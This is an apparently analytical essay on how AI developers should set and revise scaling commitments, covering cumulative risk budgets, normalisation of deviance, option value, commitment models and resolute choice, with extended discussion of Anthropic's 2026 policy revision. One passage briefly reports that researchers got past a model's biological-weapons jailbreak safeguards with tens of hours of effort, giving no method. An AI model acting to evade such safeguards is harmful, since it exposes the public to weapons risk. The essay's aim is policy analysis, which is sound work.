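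That difficulty matters less for scaling. A developer's reviewers can recognise an extra 2% risk of catastrophe as a drawback, even if a small one, so they don't need to settle whether imperceptible harms count. But they still need a way to decide how many such increases in risk to accept. In *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), an article for the University of Reading, Elson says he would take £50,000 for an occasional ache in his arm, and that £40,000 or £60,000 would be just as reasonable. He thinks targets such as 2°C of global warming are somewhat arbitrary in the same way, but that we should stick to them anyway.

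### One limit for each stage or one for the whole series

Suppose that each new stage of scaling adds an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, and that reviewers approve any stage that adds no more than 2%. The figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones this precisely. The chance of a catastrophe at some point in $n$ stages is

$1 - 0.98^n$

After 20 stages the total is about 33%, even though the reviewers approved every stage under the same rule. If they had capped the total at 10%, the developer would have stopped after five stages, at 9.6%, because a sixth would have raised the total to 11.4%.

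Accumulation alone is not inconsistency. Imagine a developer that gains 3 from each successful stage and would lose 100 in a catastrophe, which would also end the series. Each stage it reaches is worth

$0.98 \times 3 - 0.02 \times 100 = 0.94$

All 20 steps together have an expected value of about 15.6. A developer that maximises expected value and accepts those figures should approve all 20, even knowing that the total risk of catastrophe is 33%. It would choose the same plan at the start and carry it out. Other people might object strongly to the gamble, since they would share in the catastrophe, but their objection would be to the developer's values rather than its consistency.

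A developer makes a mistake if it would have refused a 33% risk when offered the whole series of stages at once, but reaches that risk by judging each stage against the previous one rather than against the start.

But a budget for total risk also has a problem, because once the developer has survived five stages, those risks are in the past and the sixth stage looks exactly like the first. Tenenbaum and Raffman illustrate this with a smoker for whom every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. If each cigarette also gives the same pleasure, then under standard decision theory it is rational to smoke either every cigarette or none. The theory can't justify smoking a few and then quitting to avoid too much risk. They think someone who does this is plainly rational, and they count this against the standard theory.

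A developer persuaded by the smoker's arithmetic might open a new 10% budget after stage five, and another after stage ten. If it could have foreseen this, its original plan to stop was never one it would carry out. In this case, the accumulation does involve dynamic inconsistency.

There are two reasons to keep counting risk from the first stage, and neither requires a new theory of rationality. First, some risks continue after the stage that created them. A model that the developer has already released, or whose weights someone has copied, can still cause harm years later. Second, if a catastrophe would also wipe out the earlier gains, the expected loss grows with each success. After 16 stages the developer has gained 48, so the seventeenth would carry an expected loss of $0.02 \times 148 = 2.96$ for an expected gain of 2.94. The developer should therefore stop after 16 stages, even under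 the standard theory. With these numbers, that still means accepting a total risk of about 28%, so the argument supports having some limit more than it supports a limit of 10%.

A risk budget also requires better estimates than comparing each stage with the last. Reviewers can judge whether a new model is only slightly more dangerous than the current one by comparing the two directly, but to know how much of a 10% budget is left, they have to estimate the numerical risk of every stage so far. If they believe the risk is 2% per stage when it is actually 4%, they will stop after five stages, having run a total risk of about 18%.

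### How the baseline moves

The 33% depends on the risks being independent. If all 20 stages could fail only for one shared reason, such as a flaw in the method the developer uses to control every model, surviving the first stage would show that the flaw isn't there. The total risk would stay at 2% however many stages followed. Developers can therefore legitimately take some comfort from a good record.

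A developer can easily read too much into a run of successes. With a 2% risk at each stage, it would get through five stages about 90% of the time, and with a 10% risk it would still do so 59% of the time. Five successes are therefore weak evidence of which risk it is running.

NASA is the best-known example of an organisation that became overconfident because of past success. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing seven people, because rubber seals called O-rings had let hot gas escape from a booster rocket. The designers had assumed that the gas would not damage the rings at all. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the official investigation's archive and her own interviews to reconstruct how engineers and managers had dealt with the rings in the years before the accident.

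Engineers first found O-ring damage after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Tests suggested that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal, so they classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Similar damage on later flights no longer surprised them, and when they found worse damage, they did more analysis and widened their definition of what was acceptable. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official investigation, noted that when a ring had eroded a third of the way to failure, officials spoke of a safety factor of three.

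Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find that they knowingly broke them to launch on time. The group's idea of a normal flight had changed. The 24 successful flights before the disaster seemed to support this new idea, but even a shuttle with a 4% chance of being lost on each flight would have a better than one-in-three chance of surviving 24 flights.

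Vaughan studied a single disaster whose outcome she already knew. Organisations constantly accept small departures from a design, usually without harm, and one case can't show how often this ends badly. Not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, warned in 1985 that a failure could cost lives. The night before the launch, the company's engineers advised against flying in such cold weather, and its managers overruled them. The managers' decision looks more like the result of ordinary pressure than of a gradual loss of alarm. The investigation into the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia found a similar history of accepting damage from falling foam, but Vaughan helped write its report, so it isn't an independent test of her theory.

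For an AI developer, the equivalent of a damaged ring would be a worrying test result. Several developers had one in 2025, when they couldn't rule out that new models would help novices make weapons. If their frameworks allowed release with added safeguards, they were following their plans. This would become normalisation if the next model's reviewers treated that result as the baseline and asked only whether the new result was much worse.

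The psychologist Barry Staw described another way past decisions can distort later ones. In an experiment published in 1976, 240 business students played the part of a financial officer at a struggling company. Some of them chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for product development, while others learned that a predecessor had made the choice. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well over the next five years and others that it had done badly, and asked them all to split another $20 million between the two divisions. On average, those who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million, while the other groups gave the previously chosen division less than $10 million. Staw called this pattern escalation of commitment, and explained it as an attempt to justify the first decision.

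Later results are mixed. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's scenario to Polish participants and analysed answers from 365 of them. They found no escalation. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing better. Staw had asked the responsible students to justify their first choice in writing, and the 2021 study left out this step, which may have weakened the effect. Białek and colleagues also list earlier attempts with conflicting results, including one that found escalation among German participants but not Chinese ones. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw.

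Even if the effect is real, it fits scaling less well than Vaughan's account does. Staw's students escalated after bad news, whereas a developer deciding whether to continue has usually just had a commercial success. Escalation is more likely to matter when a released model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer said, and the people who approved it have to judge the next one. One remedy is to give the later decision to someone else, which Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested in a working organisation, finding conditional support.

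The baseline can also move because of what other companies do. Meta's promise to stop, for example, might not apply once another company's model is just as dangerous. If two companies each judge their next model against the other's latest, both can truthfully say that each release adds very little danger, even as the danger from the best available model keeps growing.

All of these would worsen a ratchet, in which reviewers judge each stage's risk against that of the stage before. Suppose they allow each stage to be a tenth riskier than the last, starting from 2%. By the twentieth stage they are approving a 12% risk, and the combined risk of all twenty is about 70%. The standard here loosens with each stage, whereas economists use "ratchet effect" for one that tightens. When a factory beats its target, the planner raises the next year's target, so the managers learn to hold back.

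### When later stages are safer

The example assumes that a later stage is at least as dangerous as an earlier one. Someone who favours continuing can reply that better models help with safety research, so that each stage makes the next one safer. The total then depends on how quickly the risk falls:

| Stages completed | Each stage adds 2% | Each stage a tenth riskier than the last | Each stage a fifth safer than the last |
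|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 27.7% | 8.6% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 69.6% | 9.5% |

If each stage carries a fifth less risk than the last, the total risk never reaches 10%, and the developer could continue forever within its budget. If each stage carries only a tenth less risk, the budget still runs out, after seven stages instead of five.

The reply is even stronger if new models also reduce existing dangers, for example by finding flaws in older models that people use. Suppose a sixth stage would add a 2% risk but remove a 3% risk remaining from the first five. Stopping after five would then leave the developer with more risk than continuing. A sensible budget therefore has to count the risks a stage removes as well as those it adds, so a fixed limit of five stages would be a poor substitute.

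But a developer can give this reply before every stage, just as the self-torturer has what Quinn called a "clear and repeatable reason" to turn the dial again. The next model will always be better at safety research than the current one. It will usually be better at dangerous things too, so the developer has to estimate which effect is larger. A budget lets reviewers check that estimate. If each stage is a fifth safer than the last, the sixth should carry a risk of about 0.7%. If reviewers find that the risk has stayed at 2%, the promised improvement hasn't happened, and the sixth stage would take the total past 10%.

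## The case for leaving developers free to revise

A promise to pause depends on guesses, made years ahead, about dangers, safeguards and the rest of the industry. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic guessed badly, and that a developer should be free to replace a rule that has stopped reducing risk. He helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that took effect in February 2026. The new version dropped the implied promise to pause alone if safeguards weren't ready.

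Karnofsky writes, "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons," but he doesn't think every change should be hard. He judges a rule by how much risk it removes for the trouble it causes the business, and he cares about that trouble because it can harm safety. A burdensome rule with small benefits takes staff away from more useful work and encourages them to meet its letter while ignoring its purpose. It can also turn people against safety rules in general.

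### Rules written too early

A rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the people who wrote it foresaw the future well, but harder to do the right thing if they didn't.

Karnofsky's example is security. The old RSP led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing theft of its model weights, particularly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the rule required. Some thought it covered theft by skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, a standard he considers unrealistic to meet in the time they had. Others thought it excluded such employees, in which case Anthropic would probably have met the standard even without the new limits.

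A rule that requires a pause could go wrong in the same way. Karnofsky expects that, in the political climate of early 2026, a company that paused alone would look deluded and would help its rivals raise money and recruit. He also thinks a call for everyone to slow down is more credible from a company that is winning. He can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but he has "very low confidence" that he could define them well enough to commit to a pause in advance.

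Drake Thomas, who also works at Anthropic, makes a related point in remarks that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says that precise thresholds turned out to be extremely hard to specify years ahead, and that because companies tried them voluntarily first, nobody locked a bad idea into regulation.

### Targets out of reach

Karnofsky thinks one part of the old policy worked well. It pushed Anthropic to make its models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) from users seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. This took work from many departments with other priorities, and he believes it wouldn't have happened without something like the RSP. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, commented on the post that the protection amounted to little because he thought about ten hours of effort would defeat it. A researcher who had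 got past the biology safeguards put the work at about 40 hours and said Anthropic had since fixed the flaw.

The next level of safeguards was much more demanding, and people generally understood it to mean protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the strictest level of security for weights "currently not possible". According to Karnofsky, the work lost its urgency because staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope they wouldn't have to meet the standard soon.

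An unreachable target stops motivating people, as an example with invented numbers shows. Say a pause would cost a developer 100, and an intense effort to finish the safeguards in time would cost it 10. If the effort raises the chance of success from 20% to 70%, it saves the developer 50 on average, so it is well worth making. If it raises the chance only from 1% to 3%, it saves 2 on average, and the developer does better not to try. Even if the cost of the pause doubled, the effort would save only 4, which is still less than it costs.

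Karnofsky concludes that targets should be ambitious but achievable. He says he would run a faster 5K by trying to beat his own record than by trying to beat the world record. The new RSP therefore comes with a roadmap of public goals. Anthropic will grade itself on them, but there is no threat of a pause if the company falls short. Karnofsky hopes that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews will be enough, but calls this an open question.

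The numbers support choosing a nearer target, but not removing the threat of a pause, which still adds to the developer's effort when the target is within reach. Anthropic did its work on jailbreaks under that threat. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came from everyone at the company knowing that its leaders had publicly backed the goal. He may be right, but both pressures were present at once, so the jailbreak work can't show which mattered more.

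### The pressure to find a model safe

The threat of a pause also gives a developer a reason to decide that its model is below the threshold. In the example, a developer with a 70% chance of finishing its safeguards expects to lose 30 from a pause, while a developer whose target is out of reach expects to lose 99. If either could avoid the loss by concluding that its model doesn't need the safeguards, that conclusion would be worth more than three times as much to the second developer.

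Karnofsky writes that he felt this pressure at Anthropic. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged the company while doing little visible good. This created enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements.

Using an escape clause would have created a similar problem. Williams and Freund (2026) point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and invoked the clause when the time came. But it would then have had a reason to argue that its own models added little to the risk, even if they added a lot. Williams and Freund think Anthropic did better to drop the promise openly than to keep one it wouldn't follow.

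The commenter aysja read Karnofsky's admission as evidence against Anthropic. Aysja argued that if the prospect of a pause creates pressure to misstate the risk, this casts doubt on whether Anthropic can govern itself, yet the company responded by committing to even less. Aysja added that the pressure will grow as AI becomes more powerful. Karnofsky replied that he had meant psychological pressure, like people's reluctance to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives.

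Removing the pause should make a developer's risk assessments more honest, but it also gives those assessments fewer consequences. Williams and Freund expect that if a developer admits to unacceptable risk but justifies release anyway, this won't cause the alarm that a pause would have. Anthropic's disclosure in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research is the kind of candour Karnofsky hoped for, although a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks.

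### The grey zone

Karnofsky once imagined that a developer would cross a single line into danger. The line would come early enough to keep companies from imposing much risk, and late enough that the evidence could persuade governments to act. He now expects a long "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low, but can't make a convincing case that it is high.

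In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a large randomised trial. Anthropic explains that its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, while slower studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

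When the evidence about risk is inconclusive, whether a developer must pause depends on where its rule places the burden of proof. Suppose a developer will accept a 1% risk of catastrophe, but its evidence shows only that the risk is between 0.1% and 5%. It must pause if its rule is to do so unless it can show that the risk is below 1%, but it can continue if its rule is to pause only when it can show that the risk is above 1%. Frameworks that act before a model has clearly crossed a threshold lean towards the more cautious rule. Karnofsky fears that a company that paused on this basis would seem to be crying wolf, because it would have stopped long before it could convince anyone else.

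In reply, aysja drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if nobody can measure the risk well, no developer can know that its next model is safe, so this is a bad time to remove the limits. Choosing between these views requires some idea of what a developer would learn and lose by waiting.

### What a delay is worth

In the 1970s, economists studied a similar problem, which was whether to build on wild land whose future value is uncertain. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry in the same year, developed the idea of option value, the extra value of a choice that leaves room to act on later information. A planner who ignores the chance to learn more will undervalue leaving the land alone, because they can still build later but can't restore the land once they have built.

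Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, apply this to pollution. If an authority controls pollution and then learns that it didn't need to, it can let the pollution resume, but if it does nothing, a lake may deteriorate past the point where later controls can restore it.

Option value is a reason not to bind a developer too early. It is also a reason to pause, because a developer can usually resume scaling later but can't undo a catastrophe or recover stolen weights.

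Take a model with a one-in-four chance of being dangerous. Continuing gains the developer 4 if the model is safe and loses it 10 if the model is dangerous, so continuing now is worth

$0.75 \times 4 - 0.25 \times 10 = 0.5$

If a pause that costs 1 would reveal whether the model is safe, the developer could pause and then continue only if it is. That is worth

$0.75 \times 4 - 1 = 2$

The developer should wait, even though continuing immediately looked like a good bet.

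Two of Karnofsky's claims could reverse this result. If rivals would take a permanent lead during the pause, its cost could rise above 2.5, and continuing would then be better. The OECD notes that both the costs of a policy and the benefits it protects can be irreversible. The grey zone matters because a pause might not reveal whether the model is safe. If the probability that it does is only $r$, waiting is better only when the pause costs less than $2.5r$, so a pause that costs 1 must have more than a 40% chance of giving an answer. Slow studies might not reach that threshold if new models overtake them.

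A developer might also learn more by continuing. Fisher and Hanemann assume that information arrives whatever the authority decides, either with time or from separate research. Karnofsky argues that a worldwide pause in 2023 would have removed many opportunities for useful safety research and barely reduced risk. This is a good argument for continuing while models cannot yet do irreversible harm, but it is weaker at a capability threshold, since developers set thresholds where they think such harm may become possible.

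### How much freedom to leave

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) adds temptation to option value in a model of someone who must divide a sum of money between spending now and saving. Before she decides, she learns how much she needs the money now, which nobody else can check. She is also present-biased. She can choose in advance which options to leave open.

If other people could check whether she needed to spend more, she could sign a contract that allowed it only then. Because they can't, any option she keeps for an emergency will also be available when she is merely tempted.

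For a developer, speed can take the place of spending, and safeguards the place of saving. Let $c$ be speed, $k$ safeguards, and $\theta$ the strength of the genuine reasons for speed. $U$ and $W$ measure the value of each. In advance, the developer wants to maximise

$\theta U(c) + W(k)$

At the threshold it gives safeguards only a fraction $\beta$ of their earlier weight:

$\theta U(c) + \beta W(k)$

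Dividing the second expression by $\beta$ shows that the tempted developer behaves exactly as it would have planned to if its reasons for speed had been $\theta/\beta$.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.75 and the strength of a developer's genuine reasons can take any value from 1 to 3, all equally likely. A developer with reasons of 1.5 acts as if they were 2. It moves too fast, but its pace would be right if its reasons really were 2. A developer with reasons of 2.7 acts as if they were 3.6, which is above the maximum, so no situation could justify its pace. Freedom to choose has no benefit at this extreme, so the best rule includes a minimum level of safeguards. Amador and colleagues prove that the best rule includes such a minimum whenever there is some temptation and the genuine reasons have an upper limit.

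The best minimum is the level of safeguards that would suit the average case in which it binds. In this example, it binds in 60% of cases. With a milder temptation of $\beta = 0.9$, it binds in 27%, and with a stronger one of $\beta = 0.5$, it binds in every case, leaving the developer no freedom. The best minimum never falls as the temptation grows stronger.

A simple minimum, with complete freedom above it, is the best possible rule only if strong reasons don't become rare too abruptly. If $f(\theta)$ is how common each strength is, the condition is

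$\theta \dfrac{f'(\theta)}{f(\theta)} \geq -\dfrac{2-\beta}{1-\beta}$

for all reasons up to the point where the minimum starts to bind. When $\beta$ is 0.75, the right-hand side is −5. The example meets the condition easily because all its reasons are equally common, and when temptation is slight, almost any pattern will meet it. If a pattern fails the condition, the developer could do better by also ruling out some choices above the minimum. Sometimes the best rule even attaches a wasteful penalty to one of them.

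The model supports a moderate version of Karnofsky's view. Unless temptation is very strong, a rule that leaves some discretion is better than one that leaves none, but complete freedom is never best for a developer with any temptation. The new RSP does set a minimum of unconditional commitments. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic commits to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. They call these commitments relatively modest and think Anthropic could have made more, so the dispute is about how high the minimum should be.

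Flexibility is worth less in the grey zone than in the model, which assumes that the developer knows $\theta$ exactly when it chooses. A developer in the grey zone may know little more about the danger than the people who wrote its rule, although it will know more about its rivals and the politics. Halac and Yared extend the model to cases where one period's circumstances carry over to the next. This is closer to scaling, because much of what a developer learns at one threshold still holds at another.

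Amador and colleagues also apply their model to people who aren't tempted but ignore some of the harm they do to others. The public could therefore want a minimum even for a perfectly patient developer, if the developer would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe.

### When a pause rule beats discretion

A pause is closer to an all-or-nothing choice, which makes the comparison simpler. Suppose that a rule requires a pause when a model passes a certain test. The pause is right with probability $p$, in which case it gains 4. Otherwise it is wrong and costs 6. If the rule really binds, it is worth

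$4p - 6(1-p)$

A developer that would never pause at its own discretion gets 0 without the rule, so it should commit when $4p > 6(1-p)$, or $p > 0.6$. If the developer would instead pause half the times it should, and never when it shouldn't, its discretion is worth $2p$. The rule then has to be right more than 75% of the time to do better.

| How often the developer would pause when it should | Commit if $p$ is above |
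|---|---|
| Never | 0.60 |
| Half the time | 0.75 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.94 |

Someone who prefers discretion can argue that the rule would often be wrong, or that the developer would usually pause anyway when it should. Karnofsky relies mostly on the first argument. He doesn't believe that any leading developer would pause alone, or slow down much, because of a policy like the RSP. He allows that one might pause for other reasons, but his view still falls nearer the top of the table than the bottom. In the top row, his case requires the automatic pause to be wrong at least 40% of the time.

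The result also depends heavily on the stakes. If a correct pause gained 40 instead of 4, the developer that would never pause should commit whenever $p$ is above 0.13. Someone who thinks a pause could prevent a catastrophe therefore doesn't need much confidence in the rule. Karnofsky would answer that one company's pause prevents little if its rivals continue, which would reduce the gain.

A rule that the developer will drop when it starts to bind yields none of the 4. Until then, it can still distort the developer's priorities and judgements about risk, which is roughly what Karnofsky thinks was happening under the old RSP. Even Habryka, quoted by Mowshowitz, calls the old policy "obviously unworkable", though he still wants to hold Anthropic accountable for promising to follow it.

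### Who decides that the rule no longer fits

The people a rule was meant to restrain are usually the ones who decide that it has become outdated. A developer that wants to continue is likely to underestimate $p$ and overestimate how reliably it would pause without a rule, and both errors make discretion look better than it is.

Karnofsky claims that developers don't know enough to choose binding commitments wisely, to which Mowshowitz replies, "So sayeth all those who wish to not make any binding commitments." Habryka argues that under the old RSP, the condition that really mattered was whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea, because they would change the policy if they didn't. Another commenter complained that nobody had mentioned Karnofsky's financial conflict of interest, since he stood to become very rich through his marriage when Anthropic went public. Karnofsky's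 arguments could still be right, but they are an insider's account of pressures that outsiders can't easily check.

Karnofsky answers that revising the policy was never easy. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and describes the process as "very long and effortful". He wants revision to remain somewhat difficult, but less so than this. He also thinks it was better to change the policy early, because if Anthropic had waited until the rule was about to constrain it, other developers might have concluded that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. A commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, was not reassured, and objected that Karnofsky had only said that the commitments were inconvenient to revise and ought to be more convenient.

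A year of effort, like any delay, wouldn't stop a developer that starts revising two years before it reaches a burdensome threshold. The delay also slows good revisions as much as bad ones. Karnofsky would rather have outsiders judge each change on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. Mowshowitz objects that this presumption was what enforced the commitments, because a developer that broke one could expect people to be angry.

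## The case for keeping to a plan because it was adopted

Public anger can hold a developer to its word only while the public is watching. The philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier argued that a rational agent can also hold itself to its word, through what McClennen called resolute choice. If they are right, a developer that reaches its threshold and would rather continue may still have a reason to pause that is separate from the future costs and benefits.

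### What resolve saves

In the decision tree with invented numbers, the resolute developer got 10, while the sophisticated one had to bind itself and got 7. McClennen thought that differences like this counted against sophisticated choice. In *The feasibility of resolute choice*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, he imagines an entrepreneur who offers to act for the sophisticated chooser for a modest fee. The sophisticated chooser accepts, although he would do better to act for himself and avoid the fee, whatever happened.

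But at the threshold the developer values pausing at 4 and continuing at 6, so it needs a reason to cooperate with its earlier self. McClennen's answer, which Adrian Piper discusses in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, is that the later self has an incentive to cooperate when resolve gives the best result for the two selves together. Suppose binding reduces the value of a pause by 3, so that the developer at the threshold would value a pause under a binding policy at only 1. If the earlier self had expected the later self to abandon the plan, it would have chosen binding, and the later self would now have 1 instead of 4. Both selves therefore gain from resolve. The later self would gain even more by continuing, but if the earlier self can foresee this, it will choose binding to prevent it.

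Gauthier (1994) reached a similar view by thinking about trust between people. *Assure and Threaten* retells Hume's story of two farmers who would each do better by harvesting together. One farmer's crops ripen first. He is about to retire to Florida, so he will lose nothing by refusing to return his neighbour's help. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone. A sincere assurance would solve the problem, but the farmer can't sincerely promise help that he expects to have good reason to withhold. Gauthier concludes that the farmer is reasoning badly, and that he should judge a way of making decisions by everything it brings him, including the assurances it allows him to give.

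A developer that gains 5 by announcing a pause but will later lose 3 by carrying it out is in the farmer's position. If its audience can recognise sincerity, a developer that considers only what it can still gain will get nothing from the announcement, while one that will really pause gains 2 overall, without any regulator or contract.

Gauthier's test for keeping an assurance is whether someone expects to do better by keeping it than if they had never given one. If the developer turned out to lose 7 by pausing, it would end up 2 worse off than if it had announced nothing, so it could rationally continue scaling. But it can't back out merely because it could have struck a better bargain. Gauthier imagines a buyer who offers $100 for something its owner would have sold for $50. If the thing is worth $100 to the buyer, he should still pay, because nobody would deal with a buyer who paid only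 when he thought he had bargained well. Likewise, a developer that could have earned the same trust with a milder promise still has reason to keep the one it made.

Gauthier's test gives a different result for threats, because carrying out a failed threat normally leaves the person who made it worse off than if they had never made it. Suppose a developer threatens to stop work unless its government regulates the whole industry, and stopping alone would hurt the developer. If the government ignores the threat, the developer has no reason under Gauthier's test to carry it out.

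### Whether the past should count

The economist Peter Hammond gave the most formal argument against resolve. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes Hammond's principle, consequentialism, as the view that only an act's consequences determine its value. At any point in a decision tree, an agent can affect only the consequences still ahead of it. McClennen identified separability as the assumption that rules out resolve. Separability requires an agent partway through a tree to choose as it would if the rest of the tree were a new problem with no history.

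Two developers could have the same model, safeguards, rivals and preferences, even though one had planned to pause at this point and the other had never made a plan. Separability requires them to make the same choice, but a resolute developer would pause only if it had planned to.

Hammond's example makes it easy to doubt that people can be resolute at all. Someone wants to take an addictive drug for a while and stop before it does any harm, but he knows that once he starts he will become an addict and prefer to continue. A sophisticated person never starts, while a resolute person takes the drug and then stops as planned. Most people would advise him not to start, because he may lack resolve when he needs it, however useful it would be. A developer that plans to scale up to a dangerous capability and then stop needs the same resolve.

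Separability has a cost of its own, since many people's ordinary attitudes to risk violate it. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa showed this with an urn containing 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. Someone draws a ball, and an orange one brings a fixed prize. A white one brings a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. The person has to make a plan before drawing:

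| Prize for an orange ball | Plan to take the certain $1 million | Plan to gamble |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% of $1 million, 1% of nothing |
| Nothing | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |

Many people prefer the certain $1 million when an orange ball also pays $1 million, but prefer the gamble when an orange ball pays nothing. Once they have drawn a white ball, they face the same choice in both cases. If they then consider only the outcomes still possible, they will choose the same way both times and break one of their two plans, even though they have learned nothing unexpected.

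The economist Mark Machina replied that a risk someone has already run is gone in the sense that they have "consumed" it, but that this doesn't make it irrelevant. He gave the example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets her only treat. Abigail wins. Benjamin could argue that his mother should toss the coin again, because she preferred tossing it to giving Abigail the treat outright. She can answer that he has had his chance. In *Fairness, ambiguity and dynamic consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson defend the related view that people can care about chances for their own sake without becoming dynamically inconsistent.

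Machina's reply could help the developer that has a 10% budget for total risk and, after five safe stages, faces a sixth that looks exactly like the first. If the developer can count the risk it has already run, it has a reason to stop.

The reply works less well for a developer that gives in to temptation. Lotito treats Machina's agent and McClennen's as essentially the same, and they do behave alike when preferences over whole gambles stay fixed, as they do for the mother, who still prefers the procedure she chose. The tempted developer, though, now prefers to continue, and the risks it has already run don't explain why it should act on its old preference.

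### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) asks whether anyone can intend to do what they will have no reason to do. A billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account hours before she is due to drink, and she can keep it whether or not she drinks.

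She would gladly be ill for a day for $1 million. But she knows that by tomorrow afternoon drinking will gain her nothing, so she expects not to drink, and so she doesn't really intend to. Planning to form the intention and change her mind later doesn't help, because at most she would intend to intend. Hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink would give her a reason to drink, but the contract forbids such arrangements. Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe.

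Gauthier would drink the toxin. He imagines that the donor would also pay someone who proved her intention by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth that releases the toxin in the morning. That would be worth doing for $1 million. Deciding to drink would earn her the same money without the night on the couch, so Gauthier thinks it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". A critic can agree that it would pay to be such a person and still deny that drinking is rational once the money has arrived.

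*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide agreement that ordinary rational people couldn't intend to drink the toxin just by deciding to. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both Gauthier's and McClennen's solutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely agree that the self-torturer should stop turning his dial, but there is no such agreement that anyone should drink the toxin. The case for resisting temptation therefore doesn't depend on Gauthier being right about the toxin.

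Unlike drinking the toxin, pausing can make a model safer, so a developer usually has some reason to do it when the time comes. The puzzle applies most directly to a developer that would pause only to honour an announcement whose rewards it has already collected. It also applies to a developer that promises a pause but expects to rewrite the promise before it takes effect. That developer doesn't intend to pause, just as the person who plans to change her mind after midnight doesn't intend to drink the toxin.

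### When to reopen the question

Even a resolute agent should sometimes change its plan. The philosophers Michael Bratman and Richard Holton both tried to describe when it is reasonable to reconsider.

Bratman thinks rationality puts some pressure on us to keep a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the benefit of doing so with the philosopher John Broome's version of the story of Abraham. If obeying God and saving Isaac are too different to rank, Abraham could reasonably choose either. But if he sets out to sacrifice his son and turns back at the foot of the mountain, he has damaged Isaac's trust for nothing. A developer could make the same mistake by pausing for safety work, losing customers over a few months, and then resuming before finishing any of that work. If it can't rank pausing and continuing, keeping to its plan at least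 avoids losing customers for nothing.

Bratman also asks planners to consider how they will feel about their choice once the plan is complete. Someone who keeps spending her retirement savings will regret it, which is a reason to keep saving. Someone who has received $1 million and not drunk the toxin will probably have no regrets. This would explain how Bratman can recommend resisting temptation without agreeing with Gauthier about the toxin.

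Regret is a less reliable guide when the danger is an unlikely catastrophe. If continuing carries a 2% risk, a developer that continues has a 98% chance of looking back and finding that nothing went wrong. The developer would also have to consider how it would feel in the other 2% of cases and weigh that by how bad they are, but then regret adds little to an ordinary estimate of risk.

Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), concentrates on whether to reconsider at all. He describes a resolution as an intention someone forms to withstand desires they expect to have later. Temptation can change a person's judgement as well as their desires, so someone who has given up drinking may reconsider at a party and sincerely conclude that one drink would be fine. Holton therefore thinks it is often rational not to reconsider, especially when the pressure is what the person expected or when their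 judgement is likely to be worse than when they made the resolution. It is reasonable to reconsider if circumstances have changed so much that the resolution no longer serves its purpose.

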